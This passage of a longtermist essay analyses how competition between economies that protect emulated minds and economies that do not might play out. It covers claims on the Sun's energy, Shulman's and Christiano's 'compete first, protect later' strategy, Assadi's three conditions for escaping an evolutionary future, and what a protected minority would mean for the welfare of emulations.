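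Davidson expects countries to catch up in the same way. Even a country that produced 90 per cent of the world's output would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would then match it. He makes an exception for a leader that uses its temporary lead to take resources nobody owns yet.

### Who gets the Sun?

Unclaimed resources include the high seas and unpatented inventions, but sunlight in space is by far the largest. If a lax economy captured all of that sunlight when it was eight times as large as its protective rival, the rival would have no room to grow and would permanently keep a ninth of total output. If the lax economy were 1,024 times as large, the rival would keep about a tenth of one per cent. It might lose even that share, because collectors surrounding the Sun would block the Earth's sunlight unless their owners left a gap.

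Most of the Sun's output would stay unclaimed until late, since each doubling takes as much as all the earlier ones combined. After 20 doublings, the lax economy would use only about a thousandth of it, and one doubling before all of it was in use, half would still be unclaimed. So the two economies might have time to negotiate over most of the Sun's energy, but the protective economy would have less to bargain with after each doubling.

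Davidson doubts that the leader would necessarily get everything, but doesn't try to settle how much it would get. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the solar system, especially if its rivals foresaw what would happen to them otherwise. It might get more if arriving first gave a large advantage, or if it could convince its rivals that it would leave their territory alone.

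Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also doubt that space would produce a single winner. One points out that radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets give no reason to expect permanent dominance by anyone. Another guesses that growth on Earth could produce a decisive lead before anybody went to space. If growth is steady and 13 doublings remain on Earth, protections that slow growth by a third would put the lax economy 20 to 1 ahead. Accelerating growth could make the lead far larger.

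Current law has no rule for dividing the Sun's energy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space but leaves unclear who owns what they extract there. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends work on property claims in space and the rights of digital minds before fast growth makes both urgent.

Rivals have most reason to agree to split resources while neither knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers two great powers that each see an even chance of ending up dominant. If extra resources are worth less to a government the more it already has, it will prefer a guaranteed half to a coin toss for everything. A government that valued resources by their square root would accept as little as a guaranteed quarter, since √0.25 = 0.5, which is also the expected value of the coin toss.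 But a lax state that was already far ahead, or was certain it soon would be, would have little reason to share.

### Competing first and protecting later

A government could avoid falling behind by waiting until growth ended to protect emulated minds. Assadi describes a general strategy in which groups whose values put them at a disadvantage compete as hard as they can until they are safe, then act on those values. He traces the idea to Carl Shulman, who proposed it in 2012, and to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who developed it in 2013.

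They were answering a worry about space settlement raised by Hanson (1998). *Burning the Cosmic Commons* argued that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave, including which stars they choose, how long they stay and how many ships they launch. Settlers who stopped to build pleasant societies would seem likely to fall behind those who only expanded.

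Shulman imagines two civilisations that start to spread at about the same time, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that wants only to expand. Both send out machines that build copies of themselves at each star. The machines already need so much stored information that an instruction to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to it and slow them by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, the machines with that instruction would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a smaller setback than a few meteorite strikes.

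Even so small a handicap would be decisive in an endless race, but this one ends after some billions of light years, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. The happier civilisation could then use its galaxies as it liked. One reader objected that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control, and Shulman replied that patience is easier to program into a machine than to find in a person.

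An emulation economy could follow this plan by running without welfare rules until it reached its ceiling. If it grew at 0.5 a year, the unprotected lives before then would total only about two years of life for the final population. Protecting emulations early would also sacrifice a lot of growth for each one protected. If an economy spent 4,000 a year on every copy until its rival had doubled 20 times, and then stopped, it would be a hundredfold behind that rival and would have protected fewer than one in a thousand of the emulations who lived before growth ended.

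But Shulman's machines merely carry their instructions, and most of their mass is fuel, engines and factories, which need no protection. In an emulation economy, the policy is meant to improve the lives of the workers themselves. A government that postponed protection would let employers overwork and delete people for 42 years so that others could live well afterwards. It could keep a saved copy of every deleted worker and restart her once growth had ended, which would compensate her if she then had a good life. But she would have to trust the government to do this after it had refused to protect her while she was useful.

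### Would anyone still want to protect them?

The plan also depends on people in power still wanting welfare rules when growth ends. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would experience 42 years as 42,000, giving values a long time to change. Assadi warns that competition may change what people value, so that if they later get to choose their future, they will choose one their ancestors would have disliked. For example, an economy that had copied its most tireless workers for 30 doublings might have few citizens who wanted days off.

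Christiano is more hopeful. He expects selection to favour patience rather than selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the distant future has the same reason to gather resources first, whatever she wants them for. He therefore thinks the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. Altruists lost out in the past partly because they spent what they had on people near them. They also couldn't pass on their values reliably, since children grow up to disagree with their parents and foundations have to hire new staff, but an emulation's copies start with all her values.

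Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that some altruists might survive this way, but he expects them to remain a minority. Companies and states plan strategically too, and he doesn't see how thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would be just as patient as altruists. He also thinks that competition could remove much of today's compassion because it comes from emotions rather than plans, and that this is especially true of compassion for those too weak to return a favour. An emulation who can't refuse to work or resist deletion is in that position.

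Values can change without selection. Tomasik notes that human values have shifted a great deal in recent times, although differences in how many children people have explain little of the shift. He guesses that future elites will be about as altruistic as present ones, but he distrusts confident predictions in either direction because "theoretical arguments can be flimsy".

Bostrom suggests a safeguard that would suit emulations, in which someone about to modify her own mind first gives a trusted copy of herself the power to reverse the change if the earlier version would have disapproved. A state could similarly store some of its founding citizens and wake them when growth ended, with the legal power to start protection. But whoever controlled the computers by then might prefer to leave the founders asleep. Bostrom also points out that everyone may want good lives to continue somewhere but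 still leave others to provide the resources.

Competition might not destroy everything people care about. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that human values are not arbitrary, because Malthusian competition produced them. But our ancestors competed by raising children and living in groups, and a worker whom an employer copies and deletes does neither. Selection among such workers could therefore favour quite different values.

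### Defence in space

A plan to protect people later fails if the economy never becomes safe enough to start. Assadi suggests that the physics or geometry of space might eventually favour defence. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so far that nothing can travel between them. An economy that held one group would then be safe from outsiders, if its citizens were willing to save resources for that long.

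Distance might help much sooner. At a tenth of the speed of light, a fleet would need about 42 years to reach even the nearest star. If the defenders' economy there doubled every 17 months and had room to keep growing, it would grow about a billionfold during the trip. Speed also makes the fleet fragile, since a milligram of dust would hit it with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. But the attacker knows where the defenders' cities are, and a one-kilogram missile at the same speed would hit one with the energy of about 100 kilotons of TNT.

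Within the solar system, signals take minutes or hours and ships take months or years, so distance would protect a small neighbour much less. Torres has argued that settling space would lead to constant conflict. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to him, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Nobody has fought a war in space, so both views are conjecture.

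### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi names three conditions under which competition need not decide the future.

1. A world government bans practices that give an advantage but that people don't want.
2. Independent states coordinate strongly enough to stop one another from using such practices.
3. Defence is so much cheaper than attack that each state can ignore its competitors.

A world government would have to last. Assadi notes that one that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have controlled only a small part of the time left to life on Earth. In space, it would also need extraordinary control over people far away. Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes an extreme case, in which a government keeps every colonist close to one standard personality for a million years. Bostrom suggests that a world government could delay distant settlement until it knew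 how to give all settlers a lasting wish to obey its basic laws.

A lax economy might also create the world government by conquering everyone else. Assadi's conditions concern only whether anyone chooses the future, so this government would meet the first one even if it never protected emulations. He warns that a global tyranny could last much longer than a national one, because there would be no outside world to compare it with or for it to fall behind.

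Coordination can work without a central power. Assadi's example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which limited licences in the 1970s and divided the water into numbered places. Each licensed fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved one place along every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. But a boat in the wrong place is easy to see, while a firm can hide emulations inside a data centre.

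States might make promises more credible by leaving deposits that they would lose if they cheated. An economy that doubled every 17 months would need to double its deposit just as often, or the penalty would soon become trivial. States might also jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, but each would worry that the other had tampered with them. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write innocent-looking software that would cheat a nuclear inspection. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. Software that counted emulations might be just as easy to corrupt.

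Agreements between settlers at different stars would be harder still. In the mailing-list reply *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that settlers in his model spread as fast as they can when there are no property rights, so any property rights that had an effect would slow them down. The resources needed to catch anyone who got ahead of the agreed pace would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai, who was discussing the model with him, thought other settlers nearby would have to do the policing.

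Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi gives no numbers, but someone who puts the three probabilities at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 should think an evolutionary future at least 15 per cent likely, or 12 per cent if she also sees a one-in-five chance that humans go extinct or lose control to AI first. To be 99 per cent sure of avoiding that future, she would need the three probabilities to multiply to at most 0.01. She could get there, for example, by thinking each condition at least 78 per cent likely to hold even if the ones before it failed. Assadi argues that few people could justify that much confidence.

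### Is a small growth gap a fourth way out?

The lower bound holds only if nothing else can prevent an evolutionary future. A protective economy might also keep a large share because its rules slow growth only slightly and growth stops before the gap becomes large. If 30 doublings remained and its growth rate were 1 per cent lower, it would end up with 45 per cent of the two economies' combined output.

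Once growth stopped, a protected economy would still need some defence, but much less than if growth continued. A fixed defensive advantage only delays conquest while growth lasts, but it can be enough once both economies have stopped growing. If an attacker needed three times the defender's resources, a rival 1.23 times as large couldn't conquer the protected economy, but one eight times as large could. Holding off the larger rival would take a defensive advantage of more than eight to one.

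Welfare rules would also be less of a disadvantage after the ceiling. Suppose the two economies have equal output and the protective one spends a third of its surplus on welfare. If both spent the rest of their surplus on arms, the lax state would have one and a half times as many weapons, but that ratio would stay constant instead of growing every year. A cap on copies is the most damaging rule for a growing economy, but it would do very little harm to one that could no longer expand.

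However, the rapid technological change that Assadi thinks lets costly practices survive today would have ended. A protective state might survive one century easily but eventually lose a war, or repeal its rules in a bad year. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, treats this kind of inherent disadvantage for good values as the hardest version of the problem.

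The fourth way out also fails if growth accelerates and techniques don't spread. A handicap of 1 per cent then leaves the protective economy behind by a factor of ten million by the time its rival could seize everything unclaimed. If techniques spread freely, the two growth rates stay in proportion and the figures in the table hold. The protective economy would therefore be better off if its rival's techniques spread, or if it had a head start slightly larger than its handicap.

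Few protective rules slow growth by as little as 1 per cent. Pleasant virtual surroundings and light inspection do, but even one day off in seven leaves the lax economy 32 times as large as the protective one. A government could adopt stricter rules and still keep the gap small if emulations did only a small part of the work. In the earlier case where they held one job in ten, spending 4,000 a year on each would slow growth by about 3 per cent and leave the lax economy twice as large after 30 doublings. A protective economy could therefore keep a lasting share if its rules barely slowed growth or it had few emulated workers, but not if it depended on emulations and gave them short hours.

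Someone who accepts this would add a fourth factor to Assadi's formula, the chance that the gap is too large or that a rival seizes what remains. Setting this factor at 0.7 would reduce the lower bound from 15 per cent to about 10 per cent.

### A protected minority

An economy can survive with all its protections and still hold only a tiny share of the world's emulations. After 20 doublings, the economy that trails by 1,024 to 1 would be about a million times larger than when it began. Its citizens might live extremely well, and in their daily lives they would hardly notice that it had fallen behind. But almost every emulation would live elsewhere, under whatever terms its employer chose.

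The protected economy's share of all emulations would be smaller than its share of output, because a protected emulation costs more to support. Suppose the two economies end up with equal output and spend all of it on running emulations, at 2,000 a year for an unprotected copy and 6,000 for a protected one. The lax economy then has three times as many emulations, so a quarter of all emulations are protected. If the lax economy's output is eight times as large, the protected share is 4 per cent.

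How bad this would be depends on what protection is for. A government that had a duty only to its own emulations would have met it. Someone who wanted as many good lives as possible would regret the lost resources, as Bostrom does, but would be glad of the protected lives. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent suffering would care less about the size of the protective economy than about what happens in the lax one. Tomasik (2011) thinks in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that spreading into space would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it, and recommends working to make such a future more humane.

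The protective economy could try to buy better treatment for emulations elsewhere. Comforts that added 5 per cent to running costs would be among the cheapest improvements. If the lax economy spent all its output on running emulations and produced 8 times as much as the protective economy, providing these comforts to all its emulations would cost 40 per cent of the protective economy's output. If it produced 1,024 times as much, they would cost 51 times the protective economy's output.
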